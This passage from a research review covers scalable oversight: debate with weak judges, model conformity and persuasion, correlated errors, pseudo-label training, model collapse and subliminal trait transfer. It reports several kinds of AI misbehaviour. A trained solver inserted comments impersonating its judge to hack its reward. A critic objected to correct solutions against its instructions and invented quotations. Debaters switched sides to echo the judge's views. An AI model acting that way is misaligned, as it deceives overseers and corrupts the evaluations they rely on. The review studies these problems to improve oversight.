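When a story is hidden from the judge, debaters can easily help by reporting what it says. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge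 answer alone.

Consultancy is also easy to beat if the consultant has to lie half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made a fairer comparison. One model proposed and defended its own solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the judge could see the whole problem. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed. The table shows the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

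| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. More rounds of rebuttal again made no difference.

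People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life". About half started with a false belief. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance.

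That is a real improvement, but 57.6% isn't much better than chance and is far below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had suggested majority votes as a remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear.

The same debates sometimes made model judges less accurate. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small Gemma 3 model's fell from 72% to 48%. A weak judge may therefore do better by ignoring both debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two models instead work together to reduce their disagreement to a simple point the judge can check, and reports an average gain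 of 12.9% in judge accuracy. The prime-number game also ends with a check like this, which free-form debates often lack.

### Training a solver against a critic

The strongest evidence for debate as a training method comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train one Gemini model both as a solver, which wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and as a critic, which argued against those solutions. A weaker Gemini model with frozen weights voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The reward calculation did not use the correct answers.

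Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution had them. With a critic, this habit didn't develop. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

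(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic was less honest than this suggests. Some versions had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to object anyway. The prosecutors had ignored their instructions for the same reason. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

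When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the critic easily swayed it by inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. This is better evidence that refutation helps than the earlier experiments gave, although the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

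So training can favour true answers even when much of the arguing is bluff. That may be good enough if the developer keeps the solver's answers and discards the debates, but not if the model will talk to patients or voters, because they hear the arguments.

### Arguing for what the model believes

Most experiments assign the debaters their answers, so a model defending the wrong answer may believe it is right, in which case it isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore measured the models' opinions first. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models, kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, and treated these stable answers as beliefs. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the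 judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated the ones against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. So winning didn't depend only on which argument looked better.

The researchers see the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. It suggests that a model's opinions affect how well it persuades. But the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show that true claims are more persuasive than false ones, and a model that sincerely believed something false might have the same advantage.

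Another possible explanation is that the judge favoured views it already held. When both models spoke at once, it chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of trials, regardless of which model argued for it. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, as models with similar training might, they would win more often when arguing their own view. When the models took turns, the judge usually favoured whichever spoke second.

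In another part of the study, the models could choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with the models, the models often switched to the judge's side. Debaters in the original proposal also choose their own answers, so training could teach both of them to say what the judge already believes, leaving nobody to argue for the correct answer when the judge is wrong.

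## How errors spread and grow when models learn from each other

Suppose three copies of a model discuss whether a patient can stop taking blood-pressure tablets because his readings are now normal. Two copies say he shouldn't stop without asking his doctor, since the tablets may be keeping his readings normal. The third confidently says he can stop, and one of the others gives in, so the wrong answer wins the vote two to one. A developer who uses the vote as a training label teaches the mistake to the next model. If that model writes training conversations for its successor, the successor learns it too.

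Conformity, selection and repetition can each do damage without the others, and they need different remedies.

### Giving up a right answer

Debate can improve on a vote only if models correct more mistakes than they introduce. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral 7B. They formed ten teams of three, some with copies of one model and some mixed. Each team debated for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and the researchers repeated this with five different samples. The table shows the percentage of questions that five of the teams answered correctly by vote before and after debate.

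| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT-4o-minis | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llamas | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llamas, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistrals | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but all ten teams got worse on CommonsenseQA, by an average of 3.4 points. Average accuracy also fell by 3.4 points on MMLU, but it rose by 0.3 on GSM8K, perhaps because a model can check a partner's arithmetic more easily than a partner's general knowledge. The largest falls were in teams that included Mistral, the weakest model, even when stronger models outnumbered it.

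When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite in their larger test, so the direction seems to depend on the models and the set-up.

A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither partner shared it. Some of this apparent conformity is sensible, because being outnumbered is evidence of being wrong. It also does the team little harm, since a right answer is already outvoted when both partners give the same wrong one. The final vote gets worse only if models also give up right answers that would have won.

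Three Mistral models ended at 24.4% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give, so part of the loss may come from the software failing to read some of their answers. Choi and colleagues had already shown that such failures can determine whether debate or voting scores higher.

Wynn and colleagues also told the models that each right answer would earn a payoff and that their goal was to maximize it. An incentive like this can't do much when a model can't identify the right answer, and the models abandoned right answers about as often as before or, in many cases, more often.

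Deliberate pressure can have the same effect as disagreement: research from August 2026 found that trained persuaders can make other models abandon correct beliefs.

### How easily models change their minds

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models give in to falsehoods and whether they accept corrections. Its test, DuET-PD, contains 1,300 multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge and 946 on safety. After the model answers a question, the software sends it three messages, which argue for a wrong answer if the model was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. Six versions of the messages each use a different technique, such as citing evidence or appealing to emotion, and a seventh only repeats the proposed answer.

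The following table shows how often models switched after three messages.

| Model | Knowledge: gave up a right answer | Knowledge: accepted a correction | Safety: gave up a right answer | Safety: accepted a correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 96% | 24% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Average of nine models | 79% | 93% | 52% | 54% |

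A good discussion partner would rarely accept falsehoods (the first column of each pair) and usually accept corrections (the second). On knowledge questions, Llama accepted nearly every correction but also nearly every falsehood, so its acceptance depended little on whether a claim was true. GPT-4o was better at telling corrections from falsehoods, though it rejected most corrections on safety questions.

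The share of knowledge questions that GPT-4o answered correctly fell from 56% to 27%, so it kept about half of its right answers. The paper describes the 27% as how often GPT-4o kept its correct position, but it is a share of all the questions, including those GPT-4o first got wrong.

The test is hard because true and false messages look alike. Each one begins by stating which answer is "actually" correct. The model can't look anything up, so if it doesn't know the subject, it has little basis for telling true messages from false ones.

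Arguments made little difference to the seven open models. Plain repetition made them give up 76% of their right answers, at least as many as any of the six techniques. Repetition worked on the two GPT models 32% of the time, and citing evidence worked 41% of the time. Moore and colleagues had exploited the same weakness in simulated listeners with a template of bare assertions.

### Teaching models when to give in

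Models trained to resist every challenge would also reject corrections, which would make debate pointless. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) instead introduces persuasion-balanced training. Models discuss trivia questions, and the software explores several ways each conversation could continue. It then pairs better and worse replies according to whether they lead towards the right answer. Training makes the model more likely to give the better reply, which sometimes means keeping its answer and sometimes means changing it.

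Models that learned only to resist persuasion did badly when they needed correcting, and those that learned only to accept it were easy to mislead. Balanced training avoided both problems.

It also improved the performance of teams that paired a stronger model with a weaker one, and it made the order in which the two presented their answers matter less. Without it, that order could determine whether the team performed like the stronger model or the weaker one. Reducing the effect of order is useful because a developer doesn't always know which model is stronger on a given question. The method also helped on commonsense questions. However, both kinds of question have known answers, which the method needs to decide which replies to prefer.

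Tan and colleagues applied a similar idea to Llama 3.1, which had been among the most gullible models in their test. They had GPT-4o-mini write example replies that refuted false messages and accepted true ones.

| Version of Llama | Knowledge: gave up a right answer | Knowledge: accepted a correction | Safety: gave up a right answer | Safety: accepted a correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
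| Original | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Told to be cautious | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Trained only to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained to resist and accept | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

On safety questions, the balanced version kept most of its right answers and accepted most corrections, but on knowledge questions it still gave up three quarters of its right answers. One likely reason is that a model can often recognize an unsafe option from its content, but has to know the subject to judge a claim about chemistry or law. The training also raised initial accuracy, measured before any persuasion, from 72% to 89% on safety questions, but did not change it on knowledge questions.

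The test questions were new to the model, but the persuasion techniques were the same as in training. A persuader that was also learning might find other techniques that still worked. Results also vary by model. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), training against persuasive attacks made GPT-4o-mini almost fully resistant and helped Mistral 7B considerably, but Llama models stayed highly susceptible.

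### When agreement is weak evidence

Even if no model gives in to another, a right answer loses the vote when most of the models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models on the 71-model leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the 349-model leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

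Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Replacing weak models with strong ones from several companies therefore reduces errors but makes the remaining ones more alike.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Two models answer a question with three wrong options, and whether one is wrong doesn't depend on whether the other is. If each is right 40% of the time, both are right in 16% of cases and both are wrong in 36%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the latter cases, they agree on a wrong answer 0.36 × 0.6 ≈ 22% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

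0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.216) ≈ 43%.

| How often two wrong models choose the same option | Chance that an agreed answer is right, if each model is right 70% of the time | The same, if each is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% (chance) | 94% | 57% |
| 60% | 90% | 43% |
| 87% | 86% | 34% |

Shared errors make agreement between models only slightly weaker evidence on easy questions, but on hard questions, where a developer would most like to rely on agreement, an answer the models agree on can be more likely wrong than right.

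The case in the last row is plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share errors on difficult science questions, and the models were confident in those wrong answers. But the comparison included only 12 such answers, so the result could be due to chance.

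Replacing the vote with a judge model doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues had strong models grade other models' answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will accept the wrong answer. When a judge filters training data, these shared mistakes stay in the data.

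### Whether wrong labels do lasting damage

Adding votes doesn't correct an error that most of the votes share. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote among 65 of its answers is right only about 5% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes unlucky samples, which more votes can fix, from a wrong answer that the model usually gives. Without outside information, a developer generally can't tell a confident wrong majority from a confident right one.

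The paper proposes training more cautiously on questions with split votes. This method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests, but it does not protect against mistakes the model makes consistently.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) shows that wrong labels can ruin training. A model trained on its own majority answers as labels improved at first and then got rapidly worse. Its labels became steadily less accurate before the decline. When the researchers removed the wrong labels and changed nothing else, performance stayed stable.

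But wrong labels often do less harm than expected. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that a model learns from many questions at once, and each update changes weights it uses for all of them. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The voting example in the section on multi-agent debate leaves this out because it treats each question separately.

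The effect of the errors depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction. A walker who takes 100 steps in random directions ends up about 10 steps from the start, while one who takes them all in the same direction ends up 100 steps away. Correct labels for different questions tend to push partly in the same direction because they reward sound reasoning. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out.

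Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models. After accounting for sampling noise, they found that majority labels and correct labels pushed each model in the same direction. In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update would make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction of training. Flipping the same share according to answer length, so that the errors followed a common rule, sent training in the wrong direction.

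This helps explain why some experiments collapse and others don't. Errors should add up when they reflect a common misconception, or when the model trains on the same few questions repeatedly. The experiments in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, for example, went through AIME's small set of problems 80 times. In Wilson and colleagues' main comparison, training on majority labels didn't cause a collapse, but the model trained on correct labels still finished ahead.

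In persuasion training, a judge's preferences are usually of the harmful kind. A judge that favours confident messages does so in every conversation, so its errors are all in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring one kind of response everywhere, including a learned reward model, pointed measurably away from the correct direction. The juror that accepted invented evidence in Wei and colleagues' courtroom was an extreme case, because it rewarded the same kind of fabrication in one trial after another.

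### Checking answers from outside

Outside checks can stop errors from reinforcing themselves. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a second model turns each solution into a short program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that answer gets extra votes. Suppose three copies of a model say a sum is 236 and two say it is 246, and only 246 passes the check. If a verified answer counts double, 246 wins four votes to three.

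A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model scored 15.8% on AIME after training on ordinary majority votes and 20.8% with verification. On MATH-500, an easier set, the scores were 73.0% and 74.6%. The larger gain on AIME makes sense because wrong majorities are more common on hard problems. Four other small models gained between 0.6 and 3.8 points on AIME.

Many claims in a persuasive conversation cannot be verified by calculation or lookup. When a model plays a doctor, software can verify its arithmetic and a fact-checker can look up its statistics, but only people can label what a particular patient would find convincing.

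### Training on the output of earlier models

Repeated training on model-generated data can narrow a model even if no model gives in to a false claim and no filter accepts one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The model first loses rare cases. Later, its output varies much less and barely resembles the original data.

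A simple simulation shows why. Suppose the directness of human persuaders' messages follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A very simple "model" of these messages consists of just their average and their variance, which measures how spread out they are. The experiment goes like this:

1. Draw 100 messages from the current distribution.
2. Calculate their average, and then their variance as the average squared distance from it.
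3. Use these two numbers as the new distribution, discard the old messages, and repeat.

The average of a sample lies closer to the sampled messages than the true average does, so the calculated variance is slightly too small. On average it is 99/100 of the previous one. After *g* generations, the expected variance is 0.99^g of the original:

| Generations | Expected variance remaining |
| --- | --- |
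| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Nothing in the procedure favours moderate messages. The loss comes entirely from learning from a limited sample and then throwing away the source.

Statisticians can correct this error by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually shrinks towards zero. The average stays constant because a few simulations end up with a very large variance, while a typical one keeps only about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations.

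A rare behavior can disappear in a single generation. Suppose doctors ask about the patient's family in one conversation out of 100. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of containing no such question. If the next model learns only from that sample, it may never ask the question, in which case models trained on its conversations will have no examples of it either. With 1,000 conversations, the chance of losing the question in one generation is less than one in 20,000.

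Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, which has 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, and fine-tuned the next generation on those. Later models were worse at predicting the original articles and produced some text that the first model would hardly ever have written. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

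The experiment may exaggerate the problem for current systems. OPT-125m is tiny, and the researchers generated text with a method that searches for highly probable continuations, which itself reduces variety. Performance also fell only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

### Keeping the original data

The main remedy is to keep the old data when adding new data in each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this approach with replacing the old data. Replacement led towards collapse, but accumulation avoided it in models of several sizes and designs.

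The reason is easiest to see when the model is just an estimated average. The first estimate has some sampling error, and we can call its variance 1. If each generation replaces the data, it adds another full unit, so the error variance after *n* generations is *n*. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the total and adds only 1/*n*²:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

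However many terms we add, the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generations | Error variance when replacing data | Error variance when accumulating data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to many other statistical models. Accumulation therefore prevents errors from growing without bound. In this example, though, synthetic data adds no information, and the estimate is still worse than one based on the original data alone.

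Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and recommends keeping a high proportion of real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But when data accumulate, the error stays below its limit even though the real share falls towards zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing meanings of "model collapse", therefore argues that a fixed share of real data is sufficient to prevent runaway errors but not necessary.

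Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. A model can stop improving without getting steadily worse, but that is still a serious problem for a developer who hopes more synthetic conversations will keep making the model more persuasive.

Checking the data also changes the result. In He and colleagues' block-stacking experiment, models improved over four generations because a simulator rejected every plan that failed. Each check added information the models didn't have, whereas the simulation above only resampled existing data.

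Keeping the original data in every generation doesn't fill its gaps. GPT-4 wrote all of DailyPersuasion, so a developer who keeps reusing that collection preserves GPT-4's version of how people argue, and any objections it left out stay missing. Fresh human data can supply those objections. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions to become more valuable as models write more of the internet. Suh and colleagues' results support this for conversation training, since people preferred the assistant produced using a simulated user trained on real users' messages.

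### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Through subliminal learning, some traits can pass between models without appearing in the content of the training examples, so filters and fact checks can miss them. In experiments, researchers tell one copy of a model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune another copy on the rest. The second copy sometimes becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

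Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on narrow conditions. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. The transfer was strongest when the added set was neither very small nor very large, and the best size varied by animal. When the researchers trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

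The instructions used in training and testing also had to match. One Qwen model was trained on numbers generated by a copy with a preference for wolves. It then mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them. Before training, it mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. The effect appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

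However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 did pick up a preference for tigers from ordinary text that a biased model had paraphrased. The effect also occurs in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when researchers fine-tune them through OpenAI's service. OpenAI hasn't published how that service works, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not apply to it.

Training conversations resemble paraphrased text more than lists of numbers, so a persuader could plausibly pass on a habit that no one reading its conversations would notice. These two studies tested only harmless preferences, and the effect seems too fragile to be the main way errors spread. A developer can still guard against it by testing the trained model for unwanted habits under several instructions, instead of relying on a filter.
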